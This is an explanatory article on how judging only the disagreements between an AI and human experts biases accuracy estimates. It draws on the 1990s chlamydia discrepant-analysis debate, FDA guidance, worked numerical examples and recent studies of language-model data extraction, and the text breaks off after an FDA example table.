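# Biases in concluding that an AI outperforms human experts from resolved disagreements

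## How an AI is compared with an expert when the right answers are uncertain

Many studies that compare an artificial intelligence (AI) system with human experts have the AI and an expert answer the same question about the same cases, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture or how many patients a clinical trial enrolled. The right answers are not known, so a third party judges who was right in the cases where the two disagree. Nobody reviews the cases where they agree. The researchers use the judge's decisions to estimate how often the AI and the expert were right, and some conclude that the AI is better. That conclusion depends on how many mistakes the AI and the expert share and on whether the judge is impartial.

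*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (June 2026) is a protocol for such a study. It covers data extraction, the copying of facts from published trials into a spreadsheet so that reviewers can pool them. In one team, a person extracts data from 100 randomized trials and a second person checks the work. In the other, one person prompts Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, and another checks its output. The study therefore compares people working without an AI to people working with one. Each trial supplies 44 independent items, for a total of 4,400. A senior researcher, who does not know which team produced which spreadsheet, compares the two and reads the trial report to decide on an answer only where the entries differ. The investigators treat that answer as correct when they score both teams.

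An item is an agreed case if the two sides give the same answer and a disagreement if they give different answers. The senior researcher is the adjudicator here, but a panel, a laboratory test or another AI model can also fill that role. A shared error is an agreed case on which both sides are wrong, and the adjudicator never examines these under this protocol.

The protocol calculates accuracy from the disagreements alone. Other investigators also count every agreed case as correct, which gives them an accuracy for the whole set of cases but inflates it for both sides. Medical statisticians call this procedure discrepant resolution or discrepant analysis, and encountered it in trials of new laboratory tests long before language models. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of ways to evaluate a test without a perfect benchmark,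 lists it among the existing methods and notes that statisticians typically advise against it.

### What an accuracy figure measures

Accuracy is the share of cases answered correctly. To calculate it, investigators need a reference standard to supply the right answers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic tests, adopted a common definition in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007): the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition in question. That method can still be wrong, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reserve the term "gold standard" for a reference that makes no errors. In comparisons of AI with experts, the reference standard is whatever the investigators treat as the right answer, which may be only one doctor's opinion or an entry in a hospital database.

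For yes/no questions, investigators usually measure accuracy with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. In the FDA's worked example, 51 of 220 people have the condition. The new test detects 44 of them, a sensitivity of 86.3%, and clears 168 of the other 169, a specificity of 99.4%.

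Reporting sensitivity separately from accuracy matters most when the condition is rare. In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, a language model read 303 hospital admission notes and marked which signs and symptoms each patient had. Its accuracy was 99.3%, but its sensitivity was only 69.7%, so it missed about three in ten of the signs and symptoms that a physician had marked. Accuracy stayed high because most of the 122,412 possible labels were correctly left blank. The reference standard was that one physician's labels, and a second physician agreed with them only slightly more than the model did. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73 between the two physicians and 0.69 between the model and the first physician.

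Qualified people often disagree in this way. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two experts each reviewed 120 images from each of two public collections. They disagreed on whether to accept the collection's label for 24 images from the first and 23 from the second, about a fifth of each set. Written records also contain errors. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* reports that about 7.5% of the routine hospital data used as the test answers did not match a manual review.

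The choice of reference can change a score even when the answers stay the same. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* compares an algorithm with seven reviewers of brain-wave recordings and takes the reviewers' majority vote as the truth. One reviewer had a sensitivity of 75% when that reviewer's own vote counted towards the majority and 60% when it did not. Excluding that vote also raised the algorithm's sensitivity from 87.5% to 100%. The algorithm's readings were identical in both calculations, though with only five to eight positive cases, each case has a large effect on sensitivity.

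*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) distinguishes between being right and matching human labels. Let M be the model's answer, H the human label and T the true answer, which nobody observes. The quantity of interest is P(M = T), the probability that the model is right, but benchmarks usually measure P(M = H), the probability that it matches the human label. These probabilities can differ greatly because human labels are fallible. When Xu and colleagues generated pictures whose right answers they knew, hired annotators picked the most common colour correctly 83.6% of the time and the most common shape only 54.2% of the time. For the same reason, the FDA recommends that investigators without a true reference standard report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity".

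### The four groups of cases

On a yes/no question, every case falls into one of four groups, according to who is right. The shares of cases in these groups are a, b, c and d, which add up to 1. The last column gives an invented example of 1,000 cases.

| Group | AI | Expert | What the investigators see | Cases out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | right | right | agreement | 799 |
| b | right | wrong | disagreement | 90 |
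| c | wrong | right | disagreement | 60 |
| d | wrong | wrong | agreement | 51 |

The AI's true accuracy is a + b, which is 889 cases out of 1,000, or 88.9%. The expert's is a + c, which is 859 cases, or 85.9%. (The FDA guidance uses the same four letters for something else, the counts of positive and negative results from two tests.)

Group d can't be identified from the answers because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so an AI and an expert who are both wrong always agree. The FDA notes that "two tests could agree and both be wrong." If a patient has a fracture and both miss it, both answer "no fracture", which is also what they answer for a healthy patient whom both correctly clear.

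Suppose the adjudicator in the example never makes a mistake. The investigators then learn that the AI was right on 90 of the 150 disagreements and the expert on 60. The AI and the expert agreed on the other 850 cases, but the investigators cannot tell that both were right on 799 of these and wrong on 51. If both had been right on 600 and wrong on 250, the study's records would be the same, but the AI would have been right on 690 cases in total instead of 889.

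An AI and the experts it is compared with can share most of their errors. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experts predicted the results of A/B tests, which show different versions of a web page to real visitors to find out which does better. The experts agreed with one another fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.53 between pairs. But their predictions were right only 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and their majority vote was right on 24 of 50 tests. The language models in the study used much the same criteria for a good page and agreed with the experts. An adjudicator who saw only the disagreements between a model and an expert would have missed most of the errors both made. This is an extreme case, since the look of a page seems to reveal little about how visitors will respond to it, and most medical questions come with more useful information.

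Groups b and c are easier to measure. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, consultant radiologists and an AI disagreed on 319 readings, about 16% of the total. The AI was right on 174 of these and the consultants on 145, but these totals don't show that the AI missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms. The AI found 157 cancers that the consultants missed, and missed 66 that they found. It raised 79 false alarms that the consultants avoided, and avoided 17 that they raised.

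### Three claims that "superhuman" can make

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) titled their paper *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The word "superhuman" can stand for at least three claims, which need different evidence.

"Superhuman" can mean that the AI is more accurate than the expert. Xu and colleagues use the word this way, calling a model superhuman if it is right more often than the average annotator. In the 1,000-case example, the AI is more accurate than the expert by three percentage points.

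A different claim is that the AI reaches some stated accuracy, such as 95%. A hospital needs to know this before it lets an AI work unsupervised, and a comparison with experts cannot establish it, because the experts may not be very accurate. The AI in the example meets a threshold of 85% but not one of 90%. If the AI and the expert had both been right in 600 of the agreed cases and both wrong in 250, the AI's lead would still be three points, but its accuracy would be 69%.

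The remaining claim is that the AI wins most disagreements. In the example, it wins 90 of 150, or 60%. This is the same lead as the three points over all 1,000 cases, but it sounds larger because it leaves out the 850 cases on which the two sides gave the same answer. The 60% also doesn't measure how good either side is.

Published results often mix these claims. otto-SR is a system of language models that screens articles and extracts data for systematic reviews. *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the project page by Cao, Arora, Cento and colleagues (2025), describes it as having "superhuman performance". Its accuracy in data extraction was 93.1%, against 79.7% for human researchers. Those figures support the claim that otto-SR is more accurate than the researchers and the claim that its accuracy is 93.1%, but it could be more accurate than the researchers even if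 the 93.1% figure were wrong. A later abstract, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, reports the same two figures but uses the phrase "high performance" instead.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) contrasts two well-known benchmarks that support very different claims about AI and experts. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with an answer key, so it compares the accuracy of models with that of experts. Experts scored 65%, or 74% not counting mistakes that they themselves recognized. The best model scored 39% in late 2023, and models passed the experts within about a year. GDPval is a set of work tasks on which professionals judge the AI's product against a human expert's without knowing which is which. This produces a win rate, which doesn't measure the accuracy of either the model or the experts. In 2025, the graders rated the best model's work as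 good as the expert's or better in just under half of the tasks.

An AI's win rate also depends on whom it is compared with. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* counted 86 occasions on which at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were right on 76 of them. That is a low win rate for the AI, but it was compared with a near-consensus of specialists, which is harder to beat than any one of them. Conversely, an AI may look good because the people in the comparison had little training. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models know about chemistry and biology, therefore requires developers who report a human baseline to state the number of participants and their qualifications.

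An AI's high score can mislead even when the people it is compared with are well chosen. *HUME* (2025) compares people with 13 text-embedding models, which turn text into numbers, on 16 tasks. It warns that apparently superhuman scores often occur where agreement among the human annotators was low. A model that scores well there may have learned the quirks of the labels.

### Questions with more than two answers

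When a question has three or more possible answers, the AI and the expert can both be wrong and still disagree. The adjudicator then sees the cases in group d where they chose different wrong answers, but does not see those where they chose the same one.

In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction*, Zhong, Porto and colleagues (2026) took eight items that hospital staff had copied from reports of stroke procedures. For each item, a panel of physicians and medical students reviewed 20 disagreements between the staff and a language model. On whether the patient had received a clot-dissolving drug, the panel judged the model right in all 20. On the grade of blood flow after the procedure, which has several levels, it judged the model right in 18 disagreements and the staff right in one, and rejected both answers in the other.

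An adjudicator must be able to answer "neither". When the AI and the expert are both wrong, an adjudicator who has to choose between their answers will mark a wrong answer as correct. The 2026 data-extraction protocol avoids this, since its adjudicator writes down an answer from the trial report and can mark one or both teams as wrong. The phrase "wins most disagreements" is also ambiguous when both sides can be wrong. If the AI is right on 60 of 150 disagreements, the expert on 40 and neither on 50, the AI is right more often than the expert but wrong in most of the disputed cases.

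Two wrong answers are less likely to match by chance when there are more options. If both sides are wrong, they always match on a yes/no question, but they would match only one time in seven on a question with eight options if they chose among the wrong answers at random. Real mistakes are less random, because the same feature of a case can mislead everyone who looks at it. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026), six experienced dermatologists were shown 190 skin images, covering eight diagnoses, that a set of AI models had all misclassified. Agreement between the dermatologists and the correct label, measured by kappa, was 0.08 on these images and 0.61 on images the models had classified correctly. Poor image quality was part of the reason. The dermatologists' agreement with one another also fell, but only to 0.275. The 0.08 and 0.275 figures come from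 different versions of kappa, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the dermatologists' wrong answers were not random.

Free-text answers complicate the comparison because two different answers can both be acceptable. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared AI-assisted and human-only extraction on 9,341 items in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*. The two methods disagreed on 22.8% of the items, but their error rates, 9.0% and 11.0%, add up to only 20.0%. If all three percentages refer to the same items, the adjudicators must have accepted both versions for at least 2.8% of them.

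## The case for judging only the disagreements

The simplest way to score an AI is to use the expert's answers as the reference standard. An AI can never beat the expert in such a study, because the investigators count every correction it makes as a mistake. Investigators send the disagreements to an adjudicator to try to fix this without paying a specialist to review every case.

### When the expert's answers are the key

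Suppose a question has two possible answers and the investigators grade the AI's answers against the expert's. The AI gets credit when both are right (a) and when it repeats the expert's mistake (d), but not when it alone is right (b). Its measured accuracy is therefore a + d, although its true accuracy is a + b. In the 1,000-case example, the AI scores 85.0% instead of 88.9%. The expert, who is right 85.9% of the time, scores 100%.

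A flawless AI would do little better, scoring 85.9%, because it would match the expert only on the 859 cases that the expert got right. An AI that copied all of the expert's answers, including the 141 wrong ones, would score 100%. Adding more cases would only give a more precise estimate of the AI's agreement with the expert, not of its accuracy.

Real records contain enough errors for this to matter. In the case-report study described earlier, a flawless model would score only 92.5% against the routine hospital data, if the manual review was always right. In the stroke records that Zhong and colleagues studied, the panel decided 20 disputes about a clot-dissolving drug in the model's favour. Investigators who trusted the hospital's entries would have marked the model wrong in all 20. AI benchmarks have the same problem, and researchers have relabelled several of them.

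The AI's true accuracy exceeds its measured accuracy by b − d, where b is the share of cases in which the AI corrects the expert and d is the share in which it repeats the expert's mistake. Scoring the AI against the expert's answers therefore understates its accuracy only if b is larger than d, and overstates it if d is larger. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) makes the same point about laboratory tests. Errors in the reference usually make a new test look worse than it is, but they can also make it look better or cancel out.

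Estimates of sensitivity can be off by much more than estimates of overall accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues cite a hypothetical example from Valenstein (1990) in which a test that detects 98% of cases appears to detect only 67.1%.

If the condition is uncommon, a reference test doesn't have to be very bad to produce a drop of that size. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease. The reference test detects 90 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 healthy people, so it reports 135 cases. A new test with a sensitivity of 98% finds 88 of those 90 real cases and correctly clears 44 of the 45 healthy people. It has therefore flagged 89 of the 135 supposed cases, and the investigators report a sensitivity of 65.9%, even though 44 of its 46 apparent misses are healthy people.

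False alarms by the reference test lower the new test's measured sensitivity. Misses by the reference test lower the new test's measured specificity, because investigators record a false alarm when the new test finds a case that the reference missed.

### The chlamydia tests of the 1990s

Laboratories ran into this second problem with *Chlamydia trachomatis*, a sexually transmitted bacterium. The established test was cell culture, in which technicians try to grow the bacterium from a patient's specimen. The new nucleic acid amplification tests copied the bacterium's genetic material until there was enough to detect. These tests could find infections that culture missed, so investigators who used culture as the reference would count many real infections as false alarms.

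Most researchers who evaluated the new tests for chlamydia and gonorrhoea used discrepant analysis. They ran one or more further tests on the specimens that were negative by culture but positive by the new test. If the further tests confirmed the new result, the researchers reclassified the person as infected. They then recalculated the new test's sensitivity and specificity.

Hadgu criticized this procedure in *Statistics in Medicine* in 1997 because the new test's results determine which specimens are retested. The procedure also had defenders. Chernesky, Sellors and Mahony (1998) replied to Hadgu in a two-page letter to the same journal, *Bias in the evaluation of DNA-amplification tests for detecting Chlamydia trachomatis*.

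Discrepant analysis is biased, but so is a comparison with culture alone, and an investigator has to choose one of them. In *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998), Green, Black and Johnson compared the two biases under conditions realistic for a chlamydia test. For specificity, the bias of discrepant analysis was small and generally less than that of culture. For sensitivity, the result depended critically on whether culture's specificity was exactly 100% or slightly less, and discrepant analysis did not fully account for several competing biases.

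Another invented example shows why such a small difference matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are infected. Culture finds 70 of them. The new test finds 90, including 27 of the 30 that culture missed, and raises 9 false alarms. The further test makes no mistakes. Culture raises no false alarms in the first two rows of the table and 9 in the last two, all on different people from those the new test wrongly flagged.

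| Culture's specificity | Measure of the new test | True value | Against culture | After discrepant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Sensitivity | 90.0% | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| 100% | Specificity | 99.0% | 96.1% | 99.0% |
| 99% | Sensitivity | 90.0% | 79.7% | 84.9% |
| 99% | Specificity | 99.0% | 96.1% | 99.0% |

Discrepant analysis corrects the specificity in both versions, because the retest shows that 27 of the apparent false alarms were real infections. Three infected people whom both tests missed are still counted as uninfected, but they make almost no difference in a group of about 900.

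Culture's false positives matter more for sensitivity. If culture produces none, discrepant analysis finds 97 of the 100 infections and counts 90 of them as detected by the new test, which gives a sensitivity of 92.8%. Culture alone would have given the right answer. If culture produces 9 false positives, those 9 healthy people count as infected, and the new test appears to have missed them. The researchers don't catch the error because they retest only culture-negative specimens. Both methods then underestimate sensitivity, but discrepant analysis is closer, so a change of one percentage point in culture's specificity reverses the ranking of the two methods.

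AI studies usually adjudicate disagreements in both directions, which improves on this procedure. In the example, doing so would also remove culture's 9 false alarms, and the estimated sensitivity would be 92.8% in both versions, which is 2.8 points too high. When culture's specificity is 99%, comparing with culture alone gives an estimate that is 10.3 points too low.

Adjudication is still not the safer choice in general. Hawkins and colleagues show that discrepant analysis always gives higher figures than the original comparison, but that either can be closer to the truth.

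On yes/no questions, if the adjudicator makes no mistakes, counting all the agreed cases as correct overstates the AI's overall accuracy by d, the share of cases that both the AI and the expert get wrong. Marking the AI against the expert's answers understates it by b − d, where b is the share of cases that the AI gets right and the expert gets wrong. Adjudication is therefore closer to the truth if b is more than twice d. The 1,000-case example falls just short of this, with 90 corrections and 51 shared errors. Adjudication gives the AI 94.0%, 5.1 points too high, while marking against the expert gives it 85.0%, 3.9 points too low.

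But adjudication is much better for comparing the two sides. It gives the expert 91.0%, so the AI leads by its true margin of three points. With the expert's answers as the key, the AI appears to trail by 15 points. For someone who suspects that an AI has overtaken the experts, this is probably the best argument for judging only the disagreements.

### Saving the adjudicator's time

A better reference standard often exists but is impractical to apply to every case. Hawkins and colleagues point out that if investigators could reasonably run an error-free test on everyone, they would probably have made it the reference already. The best available judge may be a panel of specialists or a senior researcher who spends an hour on each trial report, so investigators have to choose which cases to send to that judge.

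Reviewing only the disagreements saves most of the work. In the 1,000-case example, the adjudicator reviews 150 cases. In the data-extraction study by Gartlehner and colleagues, adjudicators had to settle about 2,130 of the 9,341 items.

Reviewing an agreed case is also likely to reveal fewer errors than reviewing a disagreement. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. On yes/no questions, both are right 72% of the time and both are wrong 2% of the time, so they agree on 74% of questions. An adjudicator would have to review 37 agreed cases, on average, to find one shared error, whereas every disagreement on a yes/no question contains exactly one wrong answer.

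The 97% figure depends on the AI and the person making their mistakes independently. If they tend to find the same cases difficult, they share more errors, and the answers they agree on are less reliable.

### Accepting agreed answers in order to decide

An organization may want good decisions without needing to know how accurate anyone is. It can then accept the answers on which the AI and the experts agree, even though some are wrong, if the alternatives produce more errors or cost more.

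Two studies from 2026 test a procedure of this kind. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a person and an AI independently answer a yes/no question. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person's answer is final. At least one person has therefore endorsed every decision.

If p is each person's accuracy, m is the AI's, and everyone errs independently, the procedure reaches the right answer with probability

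pm + p(1 − m)p + (1 − p)mp.

The first term covers the cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover the cases in which one of them is wrong and the second person sides with the one who is right. With p = 0.8 and m = 0.9, the procedure is right 92.8% of the time. The AI alone would be right 90% of the time, and a majority vote of three people 89.6%. The procedure needs an average of 1.26 people per decision, while the majority vote needs 2.32 if the third person votes only when the first two disagree.

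Berger and colleagues then applied the procedure to six existing datasets. Two consist of skin images that doctors had checked for cancer, and two of geopolitical forecasts. The other two cover deepfake videos and predictions of whether defendants would be rearrested. The researchers simulated teams by recombining answers that people had already given and inserting an AI's answer between them. The procedure beat the three-person majority vote in every dataset, with margins ranging from 2.3 percentage points for rearrest to 10.4 points for one of the sets of skin images. It also needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

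The procedure never beat the AI alone, although the formula suggests that it could. People's answers resembled one another, and the AI's, more than their accuracies would predict, so the second person had fewer mistakes to correct. In all six datasets, an organization that cared only about accuracy would have done better by letting the AI decide. The procedure is for organizations that want a person to approve each decision, for legal or ethical reasons.

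The second study, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compares the procedure with the more common one, where a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. It used ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, on subjects ranging from colonoscopy to online reviews. Independent answers with a tiebreaker were more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. The second person had to break a tie in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

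The gain came from cases in which the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who saw advice that contradicted their answer tended to keep their answer, whether or not it was correct, and they adopted correct advice only 34% of the time. A tiebreaker who had not seen the advice chose the AI's correct answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who saw the advice. The procedure still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

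The tiebreaker procedure also needs a competent tiebreaker. In four of the datasets, some people had received an explanation along with the AI's advice, under 16 conditions. The procedure was more accurate than these people in 11 conditions, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. All three of the worse results came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone on that task were right 51.1% of the time, so their tiebreaks were little better than chance.

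Both studies could report these gains and failures because the datasets came with known answers. The researchers scored every final decision against those answers, including those where the first person and the AI had agreed. If they had treated the procedure's own output as the truth, the procedure would have scored 100% in every dataset.

The averages in *Beyond AI advice* allow a rough estimate of how the AI would have scored if investigators had counted every agreed answer as correct and let the tiebreaker settle the rest. The AI was right and the first person wrong in 21% of cases, and the reverse was true in 13%. Since the AI was right in 77% of all cases, both must have been right in about 56% and both wrong in about 10%. Investigators would have credited the AI with the 66% of cases in which the two agreed and another 22% that the tiebreaker awarded to it, raising its reported accuracy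 from 77% to about 88%. The first person's score would also have risen, from about 69% to 78%.

A senior specialist with more time would make fewer mistakes than the ordinary participants who broke ties in these datasets. But about 10 of the 11 extra points in the AI's score come from shared errors, which even a perfect adjudicator would not have seen.

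## Why judging only the disagreements inflates accuracy

Alexander McAdam's *Discrepant Analysis* (2000) shows that discrepant resolution can raise a test's scores even when coin flips settle the disagreements. In his example, 40 specimens are positive on a new test and negative on the established one. Settling each of the 40 with a fair coin flip raises the new test's apparent sensitivity to 92.1% and its apparent specificity to 97.5%. The following counts for 1,000 specimens reproduce those two percentages.

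| New test | Established test | Specimens | Infections before the toss | Infections after the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 155 | 155 | 155 |
| positive | negative | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| negative | positive | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| negative | negative | 790 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 170 | 190 |

Before the coin toss, the investigators treat the established test's results as correct. By that standard, the new test detects 155 of 170 infections (91.2%) and is negative for 790 of 830 uninfected specimens (95.2%). The coin then lands heads for 20 of the new test's 40 false positives, and the investigators relabel those specimens as infected. They now count as detected infections, so the new test's sensitivity rises to 175 out of 190 (92.1%) and its specificity to 790 out of 810 (97.5%).

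The 20 tails did not lower the new test's scores, because all 40 specimens had already been counted as errors. The scores would have stayed at 91.2% and 95.2% with 40 tails, and risen to 92.9% and 100% with 40 heads.

A coin toss can't show who is infected. If the established test was right about every specimen, 91.2% and 95.2% were the correct figures, and the toss added 20 infections that did not exist. The FDA also notes in its 2007 guidance that a coin flip would improve a new test's apparent agreement.

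The scores cannot fall, because investigators only change labels that contradict the new test, and on a yes/no question the only other label is the one that matches it. Changing a label from negative to positive adds one to both the detected infections and the total infections, which raises sensitivity unless it is already 100%. It also removes a specimen that had counted as a false positive, so specificity rises too. The same reasoning applies, with sensitivity and specificity swapped, when a label changes from positive to negative.

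Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, extend this to the test's predictive values, the shares of its positive and negative results that are correct. Resolution never lowers the estimated sensitivity, specificity or predictive values, but it can raise or lower the estimated number of infected people, since labels can change in either direction.

### The size of the error

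When an expert replaces the established test and the adjudicator makes no mistakes, a + b + d of the AI's answers to yes/no questions are counted as correct, but only a + b are. The other d are cases that the AI and the expert both got wrong, and counting them raises the AI's accuracy in the 1,000-case example from 88.9% to 94.0%.

The AI makes 111 errors in 1,000 cases, but the study finds only 60 of them because the expert makes the other 51 as well. With a perfect adjudicator, the study misses exactly the errors that the expert shares. If an AI were wrong 10% of the time and the expert repeated nine out of ten of its errors, the study would report an error rate of 1%.

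A confidence interval does not reveal this inflation. For a score of 94.0% on 1,000 cases, the usual 95% interval runs from about 92.5% to 95.5%, which already excludes the true value. With 10,000 cases, it would narrow to between 93.5% and 94.5%.

Real adjudicators also make mistakes. Let e1 be the share of the AI's correct answers in disagreements that the adjudicator wrongly rejects, and e2 the share of the expert's correct answers that the adjudicator wrongly rejects. The AI then loses e1 × b of the credit it deserves and gains e2 × c that it doesn't. Its reported accuracy is

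a + d + (1 − e1)b + e2c.

Subtracting the true accuracy, a + b, leaves an excess of

d − e1b + e2c.

The next table applies this formula to the 1,000-case example, in which b is 90 cases, c is 60 and d is 51.

| Adjudicator | e1 | e2 | AI's reported accuracy | Excess over 88.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0% | 0% | 94.0% | 5.1 points |
| Errs equally often either way | 10% | 10% | 93.7% | 4.8 points |
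| Leans towards the AI | 10% | 40% | 95.5% | 6.6 points |
| Leans towards the expert | 40% | 10% | 91.0% | 2.1 points |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 92.5% | 3.6 points |

All five figures are too high, including the one from an adjudicator who rejects 40% of the AI's correct answers. The excess is larger with the perfect adjudicator than with the coin, because a coin flip gives the AI only half of its 90 deserved wins, which happens to offset some of the credit for shared errors. A better adjudicator removes the terms with e1 and e2 but does not change d.

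If a question has more than two possible answers and the adjudicator can reject both sides' answers, the AI's score is inflated only when both sides give the same wrong answer. Suppose that, of the 51 cases both sides got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer in 20 and different wrong answers in 31. A perfect adjudicator would overstate the AI's accuracy by 2.0 points. An adjudicator who had to pick a winner, and chose the AI in 16 of the 31, would add another 1.6 points.

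### Higher than before, but not always too high

Whatever the adjudicator decides, discrepant resolution cannot lower the AI's score below what it was when the expert's answers were the key. The AI's score against the expert is a + d, and resolution adds (1 − e1)b + e2c, which cannot be negative.

The other claim, that the resolved score is higher than the true accuracy, holds only when d + e2c is larger than e1b, which is usually the case. In the 1,000-case example, an adjudicator who never wrongly favoured the AI would have to reject 57% of the AI's correct answers in the disagreements before the AI's reported accuracy fell to the true value.

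The condition can fail when the AI is much better than the expert and the two share few errors. Suppose both are right in 780 cases out of 1,000, only the AI in 200, only the expert in 10 and neither in 10. The AI's true accuracy is 98.0%. An adjudicator who errs in a fifth of the disagreements, whichever side is right, wrongly rules against the AI in 40 cases and for it in 2. Even with the 10 shared errors counted as correct, the AI's reported accuracy is only 95.2%. An AI that is much more accurate than the experts may therefore look worse than it is if those experts settle the disagreements.

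Retesting disagreements in only one direction can have the same result. In the chlamydia example with imperfect culture, the laboratory never retested culture's nine false alarms, and the new test's estimated sensitivity stayed below the true 90%. Hawkins and colleagues explain that the bias in a sensitivity estimate depends on four unknowns: the established test's misses and its false alarms, each divided by whether the new test was positive or negative. Retesting only the specimens that were positive on the new test and negative on the established one measures just one of the four.

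### What the critics of the 1990s showed

Laboratories had used discrepant resolution since at least 1984, but according to Alonzo and Pepe, the first published concerns came only in 1996. Hadgu argued in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* (1996) that the method overstated the sensitivity and specificity of the new DNA-based tests for chlamydia. He pointed out that the bias remains even if a perfect test settles every disagreement. This remaining bias is d in the formula above when e1 and e2 are both zero.

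Alonzo and Pepe credit Miller (1998), Hadgu (1997), and Lipman and Astles with showing, algebraically and in numerical examples, that this upward bias occurs when the adjudicator is perfect. Green, Black and Johnson found that an imperfect adjudicator can increase the bias. Alonzo and Pepe were most worried about adjudicators that make the same kinds of error as the new test, which means a large e2 in the notation used here.

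Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, also allowed for errors in the confirmatory test and concluded that the bias is "usually positive". Its size and direction depend predictably on the sensitivity and specificity of all three tests. The proportion of abnormal specimens also affects the bias, especially in estimates of sensitivity and positive predictive value when that proportion is low.

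An invented example shows why judging only the disagreements inflates accuracy so much when a condition is rare. A new test detects 80% of infections and misses 20%, including 10% that the established test also misses. Both tests wrongly flag the same 0.5% of uninfected people. A group of 20,000 people takes both tests, and a perfect adjudicator settles every case where the results disagree.

If 20% of them are infected, there are 4,000 infections and the new test finds 3,200. The study treats the 400 infected people whom both tests missed as uninfected, and the 80 uninfected people whom both tests flagged as infected. It reports a sensitivity of 3,280 out of 3,680, or 89.1%.

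If only 0.1% are infected, there are 20 infections and the new test finds 16, so its true sensitivity is 80%. Because nobody checks the cases where the tests agree, the study leaves out two infections that both tests missed and counts about 100 uninfected people as infected because both tests flagged them. The reported sensitivity is therefore 116 out of 118, or 98.3%.

Real data can show the effect of shared misses. Alonzo and Pepe reanalysed a 1991 study of 324 people at two clinics in China and Taiwan. Laboratories tested every specimen for chlamydia by culture and by an enzyme immunoassay, which detects the bacterium's proteins. Both tests were positive on 20 specimens and negative on 294. The immunoassay alone was positive on 7, and culture alone on 3. Measured against culture, the immunoassay had a sensitivity of 87.0% (20 of 23) and a specificity of 97.7%.

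A DNA-amplification test then resolved the disagreements. It was positive on 4 of the 7 specimens that only the immunoassay had flagged, and negative on 1 of the 3 that only culture had flagged. Discrepant resolution therefore gave the immunoassay a sensitivity of 92.3% (24 of 26) and a specificity of 99.0%.

This study also had amplification test results for the 294 specimens that were negative on both other tests, and 2 of these were positive. Counting those 2 as infections lowers the immunoassay's sensitivity to 24 out of 28, or 85.7%, which is below the original 87.0%. So if the amplification test was right, resolving the disagreements moved the estimate away from the truth. If both tests had missed nine infections instead of two, about 3% of the 294 specimens, sensitivity would have been 68.6%.

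### A standard that changes with the test

Hadgu objects that the new test's results determine which specimens are retested. This is a separate problem from the size of the bias, because a test that influences which labels can change helps define the truth it is scored against. Alonzo and Pepe consider this a key problem because it leaves the meaning of the resulting sensitivity and specificity unclear. They argue that a standard must be independent of the test being evaluated.

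Suppose culture misses a person's infection. If a new test finds it, the two results disagree, so the specimen goes to an adjudicator, who confirms the infection, and the person counts as infected. If the new test also misses it, the results agree, nobody looks again, and the person counts as uninfected. The study then counts the new test's miss as a correct negative.

This can reverse the ranking of two AI systems. In the 1,000-case example, a system that copies all of the expert's answers is right 85.9% of the time but scores 100%, because the adjudicator receives no cases. The AI from the example is right 88.9% of the time but scores only 94.0%. A flawless system would also score 100%, since it would be right in all 141 of its disagreements with the expert.

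Because a, b, c and d add up to 1, a + b + d equals 1 − c. With a perfect adjudicator, an AI's score on yes/no questions therefore depends only on how often it loses a disagreement. A developer could raise that score by making the AI more accurate or by making it give the expert's likely answer whenever it is unsure.

### The FDA's example and advice

The FDA's guidance originated in a joint meeting of four of its advisory panels in February 1998, at the height of the dispute over chlamydia tests. The agency published a draft in 2003 and the final version in 2007. An appendix works through discrepant resolution for the 220 people in its example. The reader knows these people's true condition, but the investigators in the example do not.

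| New test | Comparison test | People | Have the condition | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| positive | negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| negative | positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| negative | negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

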